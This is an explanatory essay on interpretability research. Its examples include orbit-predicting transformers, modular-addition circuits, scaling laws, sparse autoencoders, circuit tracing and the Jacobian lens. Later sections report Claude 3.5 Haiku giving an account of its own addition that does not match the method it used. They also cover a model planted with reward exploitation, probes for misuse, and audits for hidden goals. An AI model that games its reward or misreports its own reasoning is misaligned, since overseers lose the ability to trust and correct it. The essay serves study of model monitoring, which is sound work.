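The retinal photograph example supports London's view. Pixels are not meaningful measurements, and no readable model has come close to 0.97. Rudin's preferred alternative for images is a network that classifies by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but someone would still have to work out which aspect of the matching part was relevant. If a clinic wanted to use the same kind of network to find people at risk of heart disease, it should ask whether patients screened this way have fewer heart attacks than patients screened as usual, which a randomised trial could answer.

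The comparison with aspirin is weak in one respect, because an image network's behaviour may depend on the camera, the clinic and the mix of patients, as Zech's study of chest X-rays showed. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, so a trial in one country is good evidence of how it will work in another. A favourable trial of the network would support using it under the conditions of the trial, and a clinic that bought new cameras would need to check it again.

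## Planetary orbits and modular addition: networks tested against known rules

No full account exists of how men's and women's eyes differ, so researchers can't check the retinal network against one. They can do this kind of check for planetary orbits and clock arithmetic, because physicists know the law that governs a planet's motion and the rule of clock arithmetic is a matter of definition. Researchers can train a network until it predicts almost perfectly, then test whether it has learned the rule. A network trained on orbits failed this test in 2025, and a 2026 study came closer by changing the training. For arithmetic, researchers have worked out in detail how some networks reach the right answer, and found that they don't all use the same method.

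### Ten million simulated solar systems

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it did not explain why. Isaac Newton explained it with a law of force:

F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws, which also cover problems that the ellipses don't, such as a falling stone.

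Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also takes this second step. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. Language models work with *tokens*, items from a fixed list, so they divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token.

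On held-out solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stood still. But this accuracy doesn't show whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, since a good enough method of continuing ellipses would be just as accurate.

### The inductive-bias probe

When data are too few to determine a rule, a learner has to favour some rules over others, and this tendency is its *inductive bias*. Suppose a physicist sees a few readings of an unfamiliar quantity in several solar systems. She will probably guess that it depends on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because these determine how the system will move. Together they make up the system's *state*. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network extrapolates in the same way:

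1. They invented a quantity that is a simple function of the state, such as a weighted sum of its components.
2. They trained a copy of the network further on 100 examples of this quantity, which is called *fine-tuning*.
3. They recorded the copy's predictions for new orbits.
4. They repeated this with 100 invented quantities, using a fresh copy each time.
5. They checked whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions, and compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state.

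Many functions can fit 100 examples, so the researchers looked at the pattern of predictions across all the copies rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. A network that relies on the state should give the same prediction for two orbits whenever their states match. This network's predictions often differed between orbits in nearly the same state, and were often similar for orbits in very different states.

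Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn enough about the board for the task they are trained on. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned some of these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

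A network that does poorly on the probe may still have learned something useful. A transformer already trained on Othello moves identified which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random numbers.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested for Newton's law directly by fine-tuning the network to predict forces. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned the network to predict the magnitude of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems, and looked for a formula that described its predictions in 1,000 others.

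The researchers used *symbolic regression*, which searches many possible formulas for a short one that fits the data. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five random samples of the network's predictions.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
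| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no simple law, because a formula search always returns something, even when it is fitting errors. The search was able to find the right law, since it returned Newton's law for all five samples when the researchers applied it to predictions from an oracle.

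The oracle did have an advantage, because it received each planet's mass directly. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so its recorded positions give almost no information about that mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two force readings from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but the formula for its predictions, m₁ / exp(r), was still wrong.

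In a smaller test, the researchers gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor, although Newton's law appears in many texts of the kind used to train them. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may not have recognised the problem. Newer models have since replaced all three.

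### Changing the training until a force appears

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that interpretability research cannot extract a mechanism that a network never learned, so training has to encourage the network to learn one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried this by changing a transformer's training in three ways.

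The first was to replace the bins with ordinary coordinates. A network initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols and must learn from the data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. It internally represented points on a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or a force that depends on the square of the distance.

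Ordinary coordinates caused a new problem. Each predicted position became an input for the next prediction, so small errors accumulated until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors.

The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply approximately that

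next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1 and points towards the sun. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), and the time step is 0.2. The formula puts it next at

(2 − 0.9801 − 0.04, 0 + 0.1987) = (0.9799, 0.1987)

which is within about 0.0002 of the true position. Anyone who can calculate the acceleration therefore needs only two positions. Liu and colleagues compared networks that could use two positions with networks that could use 100.

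They used *linear probes* to see what the networks represented. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, fitted to match a quantity such as the force. A high R² means the weighted sum closely matches the quantity. The table shows the best R² values.

| Quantity | Network using 2 positions | Network using 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
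| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network predicts the orbit from the force at each moment, as Newton's method does, and that the second fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it, as Kepler's does.

This is good evidence that the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not a general limit of transformers. But the Newtonian network made less accurate forecasts than the Keplerian one, because fitting an ellipse to many noisy positions is more reliable than calculating from two. As in Shmueli's example with two measurements, a truer model can predict less accurately. A researcher who did not know Newton's law and chose the network with the lowest error would have chosen the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law.

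Their test was also easier in some respects. Every planet orbited a star of the same mass, and all the positions were equally spaced in time, so the network did not have to infer the star's mass or handle two time steps. Vafa and colleagues point out that a linear probe can detect a quantity that the network does not use. The inductive-bias probe would be a useful further check on the two-position network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not output an equation and that researchers have to know which quantity to look for.

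Other researchers build more physics into the model. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), researchers can recover Newton's law from a network designed to represent separate bodies and the forces between each pair. The review warns that such assumptions can also suppress the effect researchers hope to discover. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes training a network to output force, energy and angular momentum as well as the next position. The correct values come from Newton's formulas, so a network that outputs the force accurately was taught it rather than discovering it.

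Networks can sometimes find simpler regularities without being given the answers. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports on a different kind of predictive network, trained on simulated positions and velocities. Its internal activity reproduced Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and the time it takes. An orbit four times as large, for example, takes eight times as long. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, and the exact value is −1.5. Kepler's relation describes a regularity in the orbits but does not give the law of force behind them, and the researchers found it by checking for a relation they already knew. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that models trained only to predict video reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

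### How a network can add on a circle

Interpretability research has succeeded more fully with *modular addition*, the arithmetic of clocks. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p. For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1, because dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes before 5. It still learned to answer nearly all the held-out questions correctly.

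The researchers then found that the network assigns each number an angle, like a position on a clock face, and adds the angles. With p = 7, each step around the circle is 360 ÷ 7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The two angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of the number 1.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it can't simply add two angles. It combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

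cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 3 and 5, the first gives (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) ≈ 0.623, which is the cosine of 51.4°. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The cosine has its highest value, 1, when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, which happens only at the right answer. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, sets how many steps around the circle separate consecutive numbers. Here are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 at three frequencies:

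| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but with p = 113 and k = 1 the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. Combining several frequencies makes the difference much larger, because all the waves peak together only at the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

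### Removing parts to test the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's internal activity, which suggested that it was using trigonometry. Their formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. They then tested the explanation with *ablations*, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the change in its *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce.

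Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss substantially. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. The researchers then replaced 433 of the network's 512 *neurons*, its small processing units, with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. When they blocked the ten internal signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

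These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map. They show that the parts named in the account are necessary and little else is, and that a written formula can replace most of the neurons.

The account also explained why the network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on held-out ones for thousands more rounds before abruptly improving, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked what changed during training by measuring the network's performance with only the five frequencies and without them. For about 1,400 rounds the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the trigonometric *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Accuracy on held-out questions jumped only afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights led the network to lose its memorised answers.

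A graph of test accuracy would have suggested a sudden discovery. The researchers could take these measurements only because they already knew how the finished network worked, and they could not predict when the jump in test accuracy would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

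### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks can solve this task by different methods. The researchers trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59, and both reached perfect accuracy. One used the method described above, called Clock. The other, whose attention weights were fixed instead of varying with the input, used a different method called Pizza.

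Both methods place the numbers on a circle. Clock multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles. Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is nearest. The scores are

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

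Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b) / p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It multiplies every possible answer's score equally, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The table shows the right answer's score for four sums that all equal 1 modulo 7, with k = 1.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
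|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Pizza is least reliable when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It answered 33% of questions correctly with only one circle left in place and 91% with three.

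Accuracy can't distinguish the two methods, since both networks are always right. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. They also compared both formulas with the second network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tested only Clock might have taken 75% as reasonable support for the wrong account. Frequency ablations would probably not have exposed the mistake either, because Pizza also relies on a few frequencies.

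The researchers could make networks switch from one method to the other by gradually changing how much attention the networks used. More attention favoured Clock, which needs the multiplication that attention provides. Wider networks needed more attention to switch to Clock.

Whether these count as two algorithms depends partly on the level of description. The formulas share a factor, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single abstract algorithm. But multiplying and averaging are different steps for a network to carry out, and they produce different patterns of confidence.

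### Checking a known rule and finding an unknown one

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying that a network has learned a concept researchers already had in mind and discovering a new one. The orbit studies were largely verification, since the researchers looked for forces and ellipses that Newton and Kepler had described. The Pizza method was a discovery about networks, because nobody had described it before Zhong and colleagues found it in one.

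Zhong and colleagues had unusually favourable conditions. They could compare the second network with Clock, which was already precisely described, to see where it differed, and they could inspect the network's output for all 3,481 possible questions. Even so, they left a detailed analysis of how many other networks worked to future research. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was roughly 6–12%. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

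When a task is small and the candidate rules are known, inspecting a network can settle a question that measuring its accuracy can't. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) likewise notes that the description in terms of frequencies is specific to modular addition. Researchers also look for circuits in large language models, but they can't list every possible input and seldom have an exact rule to compare with what they find.

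## Language models: forecasting their performance and tracing their computations

Developers make a large language model by training a transformer to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Before they build it, they can forecast how accurate its predictions will be, using an equation that doesn't describe how the model works. Finding out what the model computes is much harder, because researchers seldom have an exact rule to compare it with, like the one they had for modular addition. In 2025, researchers partly traced how one commercial model adds two numbers, and found that the model's own explanation described a different method.

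### Forecasting the loss of an untrained model

The equation is a *scaling law*, which researchers fit to the results of many smaller models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of adjustable parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite, since nothing can predict text perfectly. The other four constants set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

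In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the constants from more than 400 models. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For about the same amount of computing, it could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The law predicts these losses:

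Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

smaller model: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The researchers built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most of the tests they tried.

The constants are less certain than the forecasts. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed the data from the published graphs and refitted the same equation. They got 1.82 for E and about 2,085 for B, five times the original value. Yet their fit predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, within 2% of the first forecast. As with the detailed model of the frog embryo, a good forecast is weak evidence about the individual parameters, so it is also weak support for reading E as a measurement of how unpredictable human language is.

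The law also doesn't explain why the loss falls in this way, or what a model with a given loss can do. Someone who knew only that a model's loss would be 1.94 could not work out whether it could add 36 and 59.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks abilities more directly. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its January 2026 update used 228 tasks, mainly in software and research (METR, 2026). The estimated horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

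METR fits an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models. If the horizon doubles every T days, it will be 2^(t/T) times as long after t days. METR's estimate of T depends heavily on when the data start. The table shows what each estimate implies for a horizon that begins at 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 71 hours |
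| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend reaches tasks that take a person just under two working weeks, and the fastest reaches tasks that take most of a year. The fit can't show which trend will hold because it contains no information about why progress sped up. If progress sped up because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on a new training method, it might slow once they could no longer increase spending so fast. It might not slow if the cause was AI systems speeding up the research itself.

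The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes helped shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although both figures were based on mostly the same models. Estimates for the strongest models rely most on the longest tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

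### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Neither kind of forecast uses anything from inside the model, although its developers can record every number it calculates. The simplest way to use those numbers is a linear probe, like those researchers used to look for gravitational force in networks trained on orbits. To detect harmful requests, researchers fit the probe's weights to examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe may rely on activity that the model doesn't use, much as a polygenic score can rely on variants that have no effect themselves. Researchers also have to know what they are looking for before they can label examples.

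Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to look for concepts that nobody has specified. Reading single neurons doesn't work well for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity h as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

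ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern, and each f is its strength, which the autoencoder calculates from h and which can't be negative. Training adjusts the patterns and the calculation to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how far the sum is from the original activity. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

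Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second concept is present, both neurons are active and neither identifies it. A dictionary of all three patterns can reproduce this activity by using the second pattern at strength 1. But the three patterns add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 2 and 1 reproduce it equally well. The penalty is λ in the first case and 4λ in the second, so training favours the simpler description.

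The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If the second pattern has a true strength of 1 and the autoencoder gives it strength a, the total is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest when a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder recovers only 90% of the pattern's strength. Later versions use penalties that reduce this shrinkage, but researchers still have to trade accuracy for a shorter list of active components.

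### From a list of components to a graph

A sparse autoencoder shows which components are active, but not how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a component is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so tracing connections between components quickly becomes unmanageable. They instead used *transcoders*, which are trained to imitate what a layer does to its input while using only a few active components at a time.

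Anthropic's researchers built on this method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version whose components can contribute to every later layer of the model. They used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how components affected one another as the model responded to a single prompt. This takes several steps:

1. They replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's components.
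2. They keep the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, exactly as it was on that prompt.
3. They add whatever activity the components failed to reproduce as unexplained "error nodes", so that the output matches the original.
4. They calculate each connection as the activity of the earlier component multiplied by a weight. A later component's input is the sum of these contributions.
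5. They remove the parts that hardly affect the answer, and group and label similar components by hand.

The default settings cut the number of components in a graph by a factor of about ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may reach the same answer in a different way. The researchers test this hypothesis by changing the activity in the original model that the graph identifies as important.

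In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed components for Dallas activating components for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas components and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

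### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition was an unusually good test because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each component was active. For 36 + 59, the graph showed separate paths in parallel. One path estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which activated a component for sums near 92. Another found the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which activated a component for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

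The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1 into the tens column. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this version of the question showed the same paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the adjustments that reduced its errors. Training did not require the model's explanation to match the method it used. The explanation describes a correct way to add, so a user who checked it would find no mistake and could easily conclude that the model had added that way.

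To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of components at a time. Reversing the group for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model output 98, as it would if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, reversing the group for "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model output 91. The researchers say such neat interpretations need caution. The experiments strongly support the claim that the two paths are separate, but the account can't yet be used to predict every wrong answer.

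The component for 6 plus 9 also appeared in text that didn't ask for a sum, which a test on sums alone would have missed. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year 1995, because the journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Even with complete data on addition, people mislabelled components. When the researchers looked only at passages of ordinary text, they thought the component for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They point out that the problem must be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of request a model refuses.

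### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, have since replicated and extended the work.

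Part of the problem is activity that the dictionary can't reproduce. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million components, of which an average of 235 were active for each token. It still left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model the error was 11.5%, but when the researchers ran the replacement on its own, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time. (They left out easy cases, where the original was very confident.)

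This missing activity may matter most for unusual inputs. The model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. The researchers tried to trace the refusal back to the request, but their method left almost all the activity on the scrambled words unexplained.

Other behaviour depends on attention, which the method takes as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph led from the letter B to the answer B, but it did not show how the model had recognised that option B, 1945, was correct.

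The replacement can also skip steps that the original performs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced an analogy about Copenhagen with a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw components for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through a long chain. The version that spans all layers reduced the chain to a single early step. Its graph is easier to read, but less faithful if the original model uses the chain.

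Tests of the whole replacement showed a similar limit. After a change to one component, the original and the replacement responded fairly similarly one layer later, but their responses diverged quickly over further layers.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still not be the only one that does. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One of the tasks was the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. At least two sets of steps compute it:

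(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the right output for all four possible inputs, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of different circuits within one small network that reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have many interpretations. They also started from an algorithm and searched the network for it, using interventions to check each match. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match several parts of it.

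These networks were tiny, so the result doesn't measure how serious the problem is in a commercial model. Researchers can sometimes separate rival explanations by finding a measurement on which they differ, as they did with Clock and Pizza, the two formulas for modular addition, but only if someone has thought of both explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary, as long as an explanation lets people predict and change the model's behaviour.

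Addition already has two descriptions of this kind. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark separately gave a trigonometric description, similar to the Clock method, of how language models add. Ameisen and colleagues think this description is broadly compatible with their own, because the trigonometric patterns also contain information about size and final digits. However, some components in their account, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit the trigonometric description.

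### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If a dictionary captures the concepts a model uses, it should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds. A detector that used the single best component of a sparse autoencoder didn't fit the training examples well. One that combined about 20 components did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the probe on new ones.

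The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its result is strong evidence against using them to detect a concept that people can already label. It is weaker evidence against using them for their original purpose, which was to find concepts nobody thought to label. A probe can't do that because it has no examples to learn from.

Probes can also fail under distribution shift. In January 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes for detecting misuse often failed when moved from short inputs to long ones. New probe designs reduced the problem, and the company used the findings when it added probes to its Gemini models.

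### Words that a model is ready to use

A method published in July 2026 reads a different part of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that makes a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change at each layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

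J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies a layer's activity by J and converts the result into word scores, giving a list of words that the activity tends to promote. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to use a word from an effect that occurs in only one context.

They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word was in the sentence.

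In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

That result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the patterns for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they first made a separate measurement of how the model represents each concept, then split this representation into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the representation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

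One test can't reveal everything a model does with a concept. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers swapped the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the language as French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Someone who tested only the model's answers or only its continuation would have concluded either that the pattern controlled its knowledge of the language or that it did nothing, depending on the test.

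The readable activity accounts for at most 10% of the total variance at any layer. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked it, the model could still converse normally and recall simple facts, but lost more complex abilities. Most of the computation therefore takes place where the lens can't read it. The lens also covers only single-token concepts unless it is extended, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

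The lens may still be useful for checking models. When the researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud" that did not necessarily appear in its answer. In a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, it showed "reward" and "bias". The researchers knew about these problems because they had planted them, and finding a problem that nobody planted would be a harder test. In one of the outside commentaries, all of which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings in an openly available model.

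### Should researchers try to reverse-engineer language models?

Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research and a co-author of Anthropic's 2025 studies, compares neural networks to living organisms, whose complicated mechanisms arise from a simple process. He and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a method able to list every concept a model represents could support claims about the whole model, such as that it contains nothing that serves deliberate deception. Supporting such claims would require a nearly complete list.

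Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more practical target in April 2025. He wants interpretability to work like a medical scan, and said the company aims to use it to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Current methods are far from that standard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

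(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

An audit that found 95% of such goals would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about their own method, saying that it may catch some problems but that finding none should change people's estimate of the danger only modestly.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is probably a mistaken approach. They say that a model's parameters can take up terabytes, and that nobody can compress them into an account short enough for a person to understand without losing the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that if such an account existed, developers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same job.

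They also point to the field's record, including the saliency maps that failed the randomisation tests. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. A team at DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The compression argument is a convincing objection to seeking a complete account of a large model, and the scrambled request for malware is the kind of rare case that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind. The argument is a weaker objection to explaining one behaviour at a time. For example, the two paths for adding 36 and 59 can be described in a paragraph, and interventions largely confirmed them.

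Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with broad patterns of activity for properties such as honesty, then measure and adjust those patterns directly. They would count safer behaviour as success, whether or not anyone can trace the steps behind it. Their approach is closer to some interpretability research than their criticism suggests, since probes and the Jacobian lens also read patterns spread across many neurons. These patterns still need testing on new kinds of input, as the Gemini probes did.

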